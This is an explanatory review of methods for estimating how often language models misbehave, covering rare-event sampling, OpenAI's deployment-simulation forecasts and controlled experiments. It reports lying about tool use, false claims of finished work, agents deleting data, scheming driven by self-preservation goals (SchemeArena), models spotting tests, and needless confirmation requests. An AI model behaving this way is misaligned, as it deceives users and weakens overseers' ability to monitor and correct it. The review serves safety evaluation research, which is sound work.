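In April 2026, Angell and colleagues introduced importance sampling with a less safe copy of the model. They make the copy by shifting the model's activations as it writes, so that it refuses less often. A larger shift produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the copy further from the original and makes the importance weights less stable. To limit this, they can blend the copy's probabilities with the original's, or let the original finish an answer that the copy began. They use an automatic search on a tenth of the requests to choose a single copy for all of them.

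With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also tested for flattery and invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. The method's advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviours.

This check only covers probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. The researchers left out requests with no harmful answers among the direct samples, because they had no direct estimate to compare with. Even one harmful answer in 10,000 samples provides only a weak check, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The method's estimates go far lower. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, it estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion.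 That estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the copy rarely produces the kind of harmful answer Phi-4 would give.

Yang and colleagues (September 2026) train the copy, which allows larger and more varied changes than shifting activations. The training rewards a stand-in signal that can rise before the failure has ever appeared. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the training adjusts the penalty's strength according to how uneven the weights have become. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs can start without any examples of the failure.

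The method also has the strongest evidence at very low probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested it on over 300 events in GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model, with independent estimates of the true probabilities down to one in a billion. For one family of events, defined by the presence of particular tokens, it was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even counting the training of the copy. On GPT-2, with 128 samples, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over events below one in 10 million. Direct sampling with 128 samples would almost always give an estimate of zero.

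Although these events are much easier to define and check than harm, the method can still miss one of two kinds of failure, as in the earlier example. Checking the samples won't reveal the problem, because they don't include the missed kind. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a stand-in that is too broad over one that is too narrow. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the training could reward any delete command. Some samples would be wasted on agents without the permissions, but the stand-in would still cover the real failures.

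#### Sampling only from the original model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (February 2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues adapted a method from the physical sciences. They cut a completed text at a random point and let the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the result, favouring texts with more extreme scores. They repeat this with weaker and stronger versions of the rule, then combine the results to recover the original distribution. The basic method needs only the model's completions.

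Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that a standard formula rates as very hard to read. They compared the method with about 4 million direct samples, using a similar number of generated tokens. The method gave much narrower error ranges in the tail. It also estimated probabilities far below those that direct sampling could measure, but they had nothing to check those estimates against. When they doubled the length of the runs, some of the tail estimates changed by almost 100%, so they regard these as likely to be right only to an order of magnitude.

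The method also collected examples of the failure. The hardest stories to read were often highly repetitive, and in one of them a character's name turned into dozens of repetitions of "ru". The model still assigned such text a high probability. An evaluator could use repetition as a simple warning sign, which would have been hard to guess from the readability formula alone.

Because the method changes one ending at a time, it may not reach a failure that is very different from the current text. When Yang and colleagues ran it on their own events, it found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, but their result fits how the sampling works.

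*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) uses a form of splitting. The original model writes many answers in parallel. At regular checkpoints, the method groups the unfinished answers by how promising they look. It copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group gets a similar share of the remaining computation. The copies divide their group's total weight between them, which keeps the final estimate right on average however the answers are grouped.

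Bad sorting can still make individual estimates very unreliable. For one story prompt, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1 in 80,000. The table shows the results of 40 runs for three ways of sorting, each with a budget of 14,336 samples. "Efficiency" is relative to direct sampling, so a figure below 1 means the method did worse than direct sampling.

| How the method sorted unfinished answers | Runs that returned zero | Efficiency |
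|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| By internal activations at first, then by toxicity | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Direct sampling with the same budget would return zero in about 84% of runs. The best version avoided most of those zeros, but its estimates still typically varied by more than the probability being estimated. The average of its 40 estimates was within 4.2% of the reference value, but that value is uncertain by about 28% because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

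Liu and colleagues also ran Angell and colleagues' method on this prompt. Its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have, giving an efficiency of about 0.6 by the same calculation. Angell and colleagues found a 10- to 20-fold saving, though with larger models and different behaviours. A saving measured on one set of prompts may not carry over to another.

On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the best weighted ensemble was closer to the reference than either altered-distribution method in all three reported categories. But the probabilities ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%, so the events weren't very rare. For the two more common categories, the estimates varied about as much as estimates from direct sampling would have, or slightly more.

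Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times more common. When they reused the old samples, the two methods with altered distributions underestimated the new probability by about 60%, while the best weighted ensembles were within 2%. An altered distribution is designed for one definition of failure and may undersample answers that count as failures only under the new one.

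| Method | Access needed | Models tested | Smallest probability checked | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Parameters | Five, from 1 to 14 billion parameters | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times |
| Trained copy (Yang and colleagues) | Parameters, and compute for training | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times for one family of very rare events |
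| Rewritten endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Completions | 8 million parameters | Roughly 1 in a million | Large in the tail, with no overall figure |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations, for the best version | 33 million to 8 billion parameters | About 1 in 80,000 | 2.16 times at best on the prompt above |

The best-checked estimates of very small probabilities therefore come from small models and simple events. For harmful answers from models with billions of parameters, researchers have checked estimates only down to probabilities of around one in 10,000.

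### The danger of producing failures to count them

One objection to these methods is that most of them deliberately produce more of the behaviour they measure. This matters little if the behaviour is writing a children's story that is hard to read. But if it is giving usable instructions for a weapon, an accurate estimate may require many copies of those instructions and a model that readily supplies them, and someone could steal either. Eshra and colleagues suggest using the prompts that RARETRAP collects to train models against the failure, but an attacker could use the same prompts to cause it.

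Agents add another risk because their failures are actions that can affect people outside the test. In the AISI evaluation that ended early in July 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations without anyone steering them towards it. A method that made such runs more likely would need an environment with no route to the outside world, and simulated consequences realistic enough for the estimate to be meaningful.

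An altered copy of a developer's private model is a new hazard, but a copy of an open model may add little danger because anyone who has the parameters can already make one. Evaluators can reduce the risk by studying a harmless behaviour instead, but they then have to show that its probability is a good guide to the probability of the harmful one. GA-AMLS works on activations, so it doesn't generate the failure, but so far it can only estimate the probability of a single token.

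### Every method needs a sign of progress

All six methods depend on some measure of whether a sample is getting closer to the event. GA-AMLS uses the target token's margin, and RARETRAP uses the length or repetitiveness of the response. The altered copies rely on a direction in the activations or a stand-in signal. When Liu and colleagues removed this information by sorting answers at random, the method did worse than direct sampling.

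The ideal score for an unfinished answer would be its probability of ending in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that, before the model has written anything, this score is the probability the evaluator wants to estimate. Calculating it exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs. Training another model to predict the score would require examples of failure, which direct sampling produces only once in every 1/p attempts on average, where p is the probability of failure. Dorman and colleagues likewise conclude that when a property is absent from almost every output, evaluators need to substitute a smoother measure that correlates with it.

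Some triggers may give no measurable sign that a prompt is close to causing the failure. Suppose a model fails only when its prompt contains an exact 12-character code, and a prompt with 11 correct characters affects its outputs and activations no more than a prompt with none. In multilevel splitting, 1,000 sampled prompts would all get the same score, so choosing the best 100 would be no better than choosing at random. Importance sampling would have no basis for making some prompts more likely than others. The rare-output methods don't search for the code, because they take the prompt as given. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ codes to try, and until someone tries the right one, the estimate is zero, as it would be for a model with no trigger.

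## Can past conversations predict how often a new model will misbehave?

If no user ever sends the 12-character code, the failure it triggers never happens. A developer with a popular product can learn a lot about what users send from their past conversations. OpenAI's *deployment simulation* replays a random sample of those conversations with a new model before release and counts how often the model misbehaves. Because the sample is random, developers don't have to guess the trigger or score near misses.

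### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who published the method in June 2026, divide it into five steps.

1. They pick user messages at random from the previous model's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
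3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. They add any new kinds to their list and fix a grader for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

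The new model writes only the last reply in each conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. This method could therefore miss a fault that builds up over many of the new model's own replies. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

### What OpenAI tested

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in the versions that reason before answering. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, covering 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as hate and self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5 graded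 every reply.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents, developers' own applications and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so the main test is GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for that model on 6 March 2026. After its release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. These final forecasts came too late for a developer to use in deciding whether to release the model.

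### Predicting the direction of change

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation got the direction right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in seven. Simulation's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

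Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. The prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so each comparison was a tie, which counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Much of the headline gap therefore comes from one category, although failing to draw out any extremist content is a real weakness in a test. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

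### Predicting the rate itself

Simulation also estimates the rate directly, while Challenging Prompts can do so only through a line fitted to earlier models. Over 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, the correlation between predicted and realised rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was about a factor of 1.5 for both.

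The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's realised rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
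| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The rate tripled, which nobody would have expected from GPT-5.2's record alone. But the forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking predicted change in the wrong direction.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates on average, as measured by the likelihood score, but simulation did not. They tested it at three stages. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least this favourable to simulation if simulation had no real advantage.

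| Stage | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Updated forecasts, outcomes still unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed a programming error in the Challenging Prompts estimates and a typo that had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. The final p-value for the comparison between the simulation and Challenging Prompts is not confirmatory.

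The simulation's result against the forecast of unchanged rates also depends heavily on a few common behaviours, because the likelihood score gives them the most weight. On fabricated facts alone, the simulation did worse by more than its total deficit, but on lying about tools it did better by nearly as much. Twenty categories from one release are too few to tell which forecast would do better next time.

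OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), compares simulation with the assumption that rates stay unchanged, but only for categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 such categories for GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* also reports simulation's success at predicting the direction of change, but omits its failure to beat the unchanged-rate assumption overall.

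Large changes matter most to a developer, but looking only at those cases favours the simulation, because a forecast of "no change" is bound to be wrong wherever the rate changed a lot. In the nine categories that changed less, the simulation beat that forecast only three times. Before release, nobody knows which categories will change a lot.

Selecting cases by the forecast is fairer. In the published rates, eight GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's realised rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the realised rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. A developer who saw one of these forecasts would have had some reason to investigate but little reason to trust the predicted rate.

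### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for something. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's study.

Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have exposed the fault before release. GPT-5's own replies had not shown the behaviour, but the old conversations already contained the user requests that set it off, so the new model only had to answer them. The method's best feature for unknown triggers is that nobody has to write a test for the behaviour.

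The fault was common, which in one respect made it easy to catch. Williams and colleagues call its detection limited evidence that the audit would catch others. Their audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no further new kinds of misbehaviour, so these releases gave the method only one new kind to find.

After finding the fault, the researchers predicted that its rate would fall steeply in GPT-5.4. The rate instead more than tripled, so their forecast was 21 times too low.

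### Imperfect replay and changed conversations

A forecast like this can fail because the replay differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different things. Williams and colleagues measured the first error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations are the same as in production, so any difference in rates must come from the replay or from chance. They measured the second error by comparing this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. The two errors multiply, and they can partly cancel.

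Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so imperfect replay must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since corrected.

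This is encouraging because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what users will ask. However, the finding covers only one step between two similar models, a few months apart. A release that gave users a very different tool could change the conversations much more. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

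### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

A replay could also mislead if the model recognised it as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

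| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | States that it is being tested | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional tests included coding and mathematics benchmarks and tests for scheming. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise them mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

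The simulation therefore lacks the obvious marks of a test. But a model that relies mostly on format to recognise tests might miss subtler differences, and the simulation clearly had some, since it produced the wrong rate of calculator hacking. The simulated model's outputs also referred less often to being tested than the real model's did. A commenter on a forum post about the work of Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and that the simulation had fewer of them.

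### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is hardest for agents. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, to read files, run programs or contact other systems, and those systems have usually changed since the original conversation. An unreleased model with access to real systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleting data.

Williams and colleagues had a second model make up the tools' responses. They replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4 and the new one on GPT-5.5. The model that imitated the tools could consult:

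- the original conversation, with the real responses to similar requests
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- network services that it could read but not change

To measure realism, another model was shown one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

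That score depends on how good the judge is, since a poor judge would also end up near 50%. A better check is to compare the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the rates were close, and OpenAI describes them as just about within the error bars. The original conversation is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, and those may be the tasks where a new kind of failure is most likely.

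### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so nobody outside the company can repeat the main study. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to have published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat dataset with each of three newer models. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. The replay also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see private conversations or a model's private reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error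 for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Rates measured on WildChat conversations had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model, which suggests that the trigger was quite ordinary.

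The forecasts were worst for behaviours involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for six such categories about 37 times as large as those for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include those six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average.

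Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Nobody has checked these results against the other companies' real traffic. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour models from OpenAI, its own developer, and that the agreement may reflect the models' ordinary quality more than any tendency to serious misbehaviour.

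### Use in later releases

OpenAI has continued to use the method in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method experimental and warns of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused the grader to flag fabricated facts where there were none.

The replay had improved by July. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI now forecasts changes by simulating both models and comparing the results, so that any bias the simulations share cancels out. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. It flagged changes at a 10% significance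 level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would be flagged by chance.

But OpenAI did not complete the fifth step for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much to compare the earlier forecasts fairly with the real rates. A good replay of an old model is useful evidence, but it doesn't show how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only release with a published test of forecasts that OpenAI finalised before seeing the outcomes.

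For coding agents, the July simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how its own staff used the model. This supports the forecast that such actions would become more common, although the simulated tools were less convincing than before, with a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistaking the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time. The judge had also changed, so the drop from the earlier score may mean only that the new judge was better at telling the two apart.

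In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks that OpenAI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders for misaligned behaviour rely on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Part of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the graders missing misbehaviour that they would have caught in Sol.

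### How rare is too rare?

OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be detected, because the audit must find it without a description of what to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. For a 95% chance that all of up to ten new kinds would appear at least ten times, each needed an expected count of about 20, or a rate of about one in 35,000 conversations. If the audit can miss a behaviour that appears ten times, the rate needed for reliable detection is higher.

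A failure rate of one in 10 million conversations is far below either limit. A replay of a million conversations has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one example, and the audit would then have to detect it. The replay would need 200 million conversations for the expected number of examples to reach 20.

Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the selection, which is importance sampling applied to real inputs. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating. Selecting conversations this way can reveal more failures for the same effort, but the evaluator can estimate how often the model fails only if they know how much more likely each conversation was to be chosen. Selection also can't help with a failure that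 depends on a new tool if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use it. For other failures, how much effort it saves depends on how well the evaluator can tell risky conversations from safe ones before the model replies.

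## Which observable conditions make a behaviour more likely?

An evaluator can use only observable conditions to pick out risky conversations before the model replies. A condition is useful if it tends to be present when the trigger is, even if it isn't the trigger itself and nobody ever finds out what the trigger was.

### A stand-in for the trigger

Suppose a model corrupts a user's data whenever a file contains a certain malformed date. Nobody has noticed the date. The developer knows only that the fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, that 2% of all uses involve a spreadsheet, and that 60% of the known faults did. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the risk when there is a spreadsheet:

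P(fault, given a spreadsheet) = P(spreadsheet, given a fault) × P(fault) / P(spreadsheet)

= 0.6 × 0.00001 / 0.02 = 0.0003

This is 30 times the average risk, and still only about 1 in 3,300. In a million uses, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Uses | Faults | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a spreadsheet | 20,000 | 6 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Without a spreadsheet | 980,000 | 4 | 1 in 245,000 |

A warning on every spreadsheet would catch six faults, miss four and raise 19,994 false alarms. Using the presence of a spreadsheet to forecast the probability of a fault works rather better, improving on the log score of the base rate by about 13%. At these odds it might make sense to back up every spreadsheet automatically, but hardly to stop the model from opening them.

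A second condition with the same figures could raise the risk by another factor of 30, to 0.9%, but only if the two conditions are independent, both among the faults and among all uses. Treating overlapping conditions as independent overstates the risk. For example, if the second condition is "the user asks about accounting", and those users nearly always attach a spreadsheet, it adds almost nothing.

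The spreadsheet itself does not cause the behaviour. If a popular accounting program stopped writing the malformed date, the association between spreadsheets and the behaviour would disappear without any change to the model.

### How associations mislead

The 60% in the example is a share of known faults, so it will be too high if reviewers have looked harder at spreadsheets than at anything else. If they catch 90% of the faults that involve a spreadsheet and 10% of the others, spreadsheets account for only about 14% of all faults. In that case, if the overall rate of 1 in 100,000 is right, the risk with a spreadsheet is seven times the average, not 30.

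Collections of reported cases make it especially hard to tell whether a behaviour has become more likely. A study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience, covered by the news site Common Dreams in 2026, gathered thousands of cases from users' posts on X about AI agents that lied or disobeyed commands. Such cases were nearly five times as common as they had been the previous October. More misbehaviour could explain that rise, but so could more people using agents or posting about them.

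An association can also arise because a third factor affects both the condition and the behaviour (confounding). Long conversations might contain more bad answers only because people with difficult problems talk for longer. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, examined 207,443 chatbot messages to 19 people who reported psychological harm. A larger share of undesirable messages earlier in the conversation strongly predicted another one. The odds were also 2.7 times as high when the user's message just before it was undesirable. Once the calculation included both factors, conversation length had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.17).

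These adjustments can remove only recorded confounders. If a chatbot consistently does badly on one topic, its bad messages will cluster in conversations about that topic, even if no message influences the next. All 19 people had reported harm, so the data can't show which conditions distinguish them from everyone else.

Rare behaviours also leave evaluators with few examples, so an irrelevant condition can match all of them by chance. With only ten known faults, an irrelevant condition present in half of all uses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present in all ten. An evaluator who tries 1,000 such conditions, each independent of the others, has a 62% chance of finding at least one that matches all ten.

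Picking out the worst cases after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate their risk. *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of 21 AI agents, found that the riskiest 10% of its scenarios accounted for about 37% of all risky actions. Some of that concentration is luck, because the top tenth would still account for about 18% if every agent had a 20% chance of a risky action in every scenario. The gap between 18% and 37% suggests that some scenarios really are more dangerous, but the ones that ranked highest would probably look less extreme in a second run. Evaluators should therefore measure a condition's effect on cases that weren't used to select that condition.

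### Changing one condition at a time

A controlled experiment deals with confounding by running the same task with and without a condition. Language models are unusually well suited to this because an evaluator can run a prompt thousands of times with and without a change to one sentence, starting each attempt with no memory of the others.

Much of this work concerns conflicts between goals. For example, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues, gave agents harmless business goals and then put them under pressure from a conflicting goal, such as when the company changed direction. Ruan, Nair and colleagues argue in *SchemeArena* (2026) that such tests have had too few scenarios, a few dozen at most, to isolate how each factor affects scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals).

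Their own benchmark has 400 scenarios. In each one, an agent gets a harmless task, a set of files and some tools, and the researchers vary four things:

- whether the agent also has a long-term goal, such as preserving itself
- whether it is under pressure, such as a warning that failure will lead to its replacement
- how detailed a hint it gets about pursuing the goal
- whether anyone monitors its actions, or its actions and reasoning

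The long-term goal had the largest effect, raising scheming to a high rate in all five agents tested. Hints helped agents act on their plans to scheme. Qwen models schemed almost every time after a light hint, while OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similar rates. Monitoring had mixed effects, and several closed models schemed more when it covered their actions but not their reasoning.

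None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of four models schemed in it. That selection may also exaggerate the effect of the goal. The agents had a long-term goal and a light hint during selection, so that combination had already produced scheming at least once in every scenario, whereas no scenarios were selected for scheming without a goal. Pursuing a goal beyond the task is also one of the grader's signs of scheming, so an agent without such a goal is less likely to be graded as scheming. Selection and grading seem unlikely to explain the whole effect in all five agents, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

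The researchers also intended every task to be solvable without scheming. Human raters who checked 40 scenarios gave them an average of only 2.70 out of 4 for solvability, so some agents may have schemed when the task seemed impossible to complete honestly.

*Propensity Inference* (2026) varied 12 features of an agent's surroundings and again found that a conflict between the agent's goals and people's goals had one of the most consistent effects. In an environment about buying computer chips, three Claude 4.5 models almost never took unsanctioned action unless there was such a conflict. The researchers suspect a benign explanation, since a sharper conflict also gives the agent more reason to ask the user for clarification. The experiment shows that goal conflict matters, but forecasters would need to know why it matters to apply the result elsewhere.

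Changing a single instruction can change several conditions at once. *The Shadow Self* tests whether an agent behaves differently when it believes its situation is real. One prompt describes a production environment where the agent's performance has real consequences. The other describes a simulation where researchers are testing the agent's safety and its actions have no real consequences. The mention of a safety test might make an agent more careful, while the lack of consequences might make it less careful. If the behaviour occurred at the same rate under both prompts, these effects could have cancelled out.

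Some conditions can also make a behaviour more likely only in combination. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies five conditions, including the stakes, the clarity of the agent's goal and whether the environment blocks harmful tools. Varying such conditions separately takes fewer tests, but if a model misbehaves only when two of them occur together, adding each one alone to a baseline with neither would show no effect. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 190 pairs but over a million combinations, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

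### Political words and insecure code

The conditions in those experiments all concern what an agent might want or get away with. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, instead tests the effect of words that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, 50 programming tasks and told it whom the code was for in 121 different wordings, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination five times, and a judge model rated the security of each of the 30,250 answers.

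Without any such wording, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to almost 50%.

Each wording had 250 answers. If both rates come from 250 independent answers, the difference is about 2.2 times its standard error. This difference alone is weak evidence, because even if none of the 121 wordings had any effect, about six would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and CrowdStrike describes no correction for that. The overall pattern is more convincing. Mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, all made the code less secure, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers often had even stronger biases. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western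 models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that anyone trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training in the Chinese Communist Party's values gave certain words negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. Just over a quarter of the answers for the Tibetan control system were insecure, compared with a fifth of the answers without any trigger words, so someone would have to compare many answers to notice the effect.

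### From common behaviours to rare ones

These experiments study behaviours that are common in the test because changes in rare behaviours take far more runs to detect. An evaluator needs about 20 runs with the condition and 20 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60%. For a rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, they need about 780,000 of each to have the same chance.

A condition's effect measured where a behaviour is common is hard to apply where the behaviour is rare, because the effect can be expressed in several ways that fit the experiment but imply different rates elsewhere. Suppose a condition raises a rate from 20% to 80%. It has added 60 percentage points, multiplied the probability by 4 and multiplied the odds by 16. For a behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the same condition might therefore imply a rate of 60%, 4 in 100,000 or 16 in 100,000.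 Logistic regression, a standard way to combine several conditions, assumes that odds multiply, but a language model may not follow that rule when the base rates are so far apart.

### Learning to predict failure

An evaluator can train a program to find these conditions instead of choosing them by hand. An *assessor* is a separate model trained on records of the tested model's successes and failures. Given only a new input, it estimates the chance that the tested model will fail. It can use many conditions together, including combinations that nobody thought of. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes the tested model's activations as input and may detect signs that are absent from the text.

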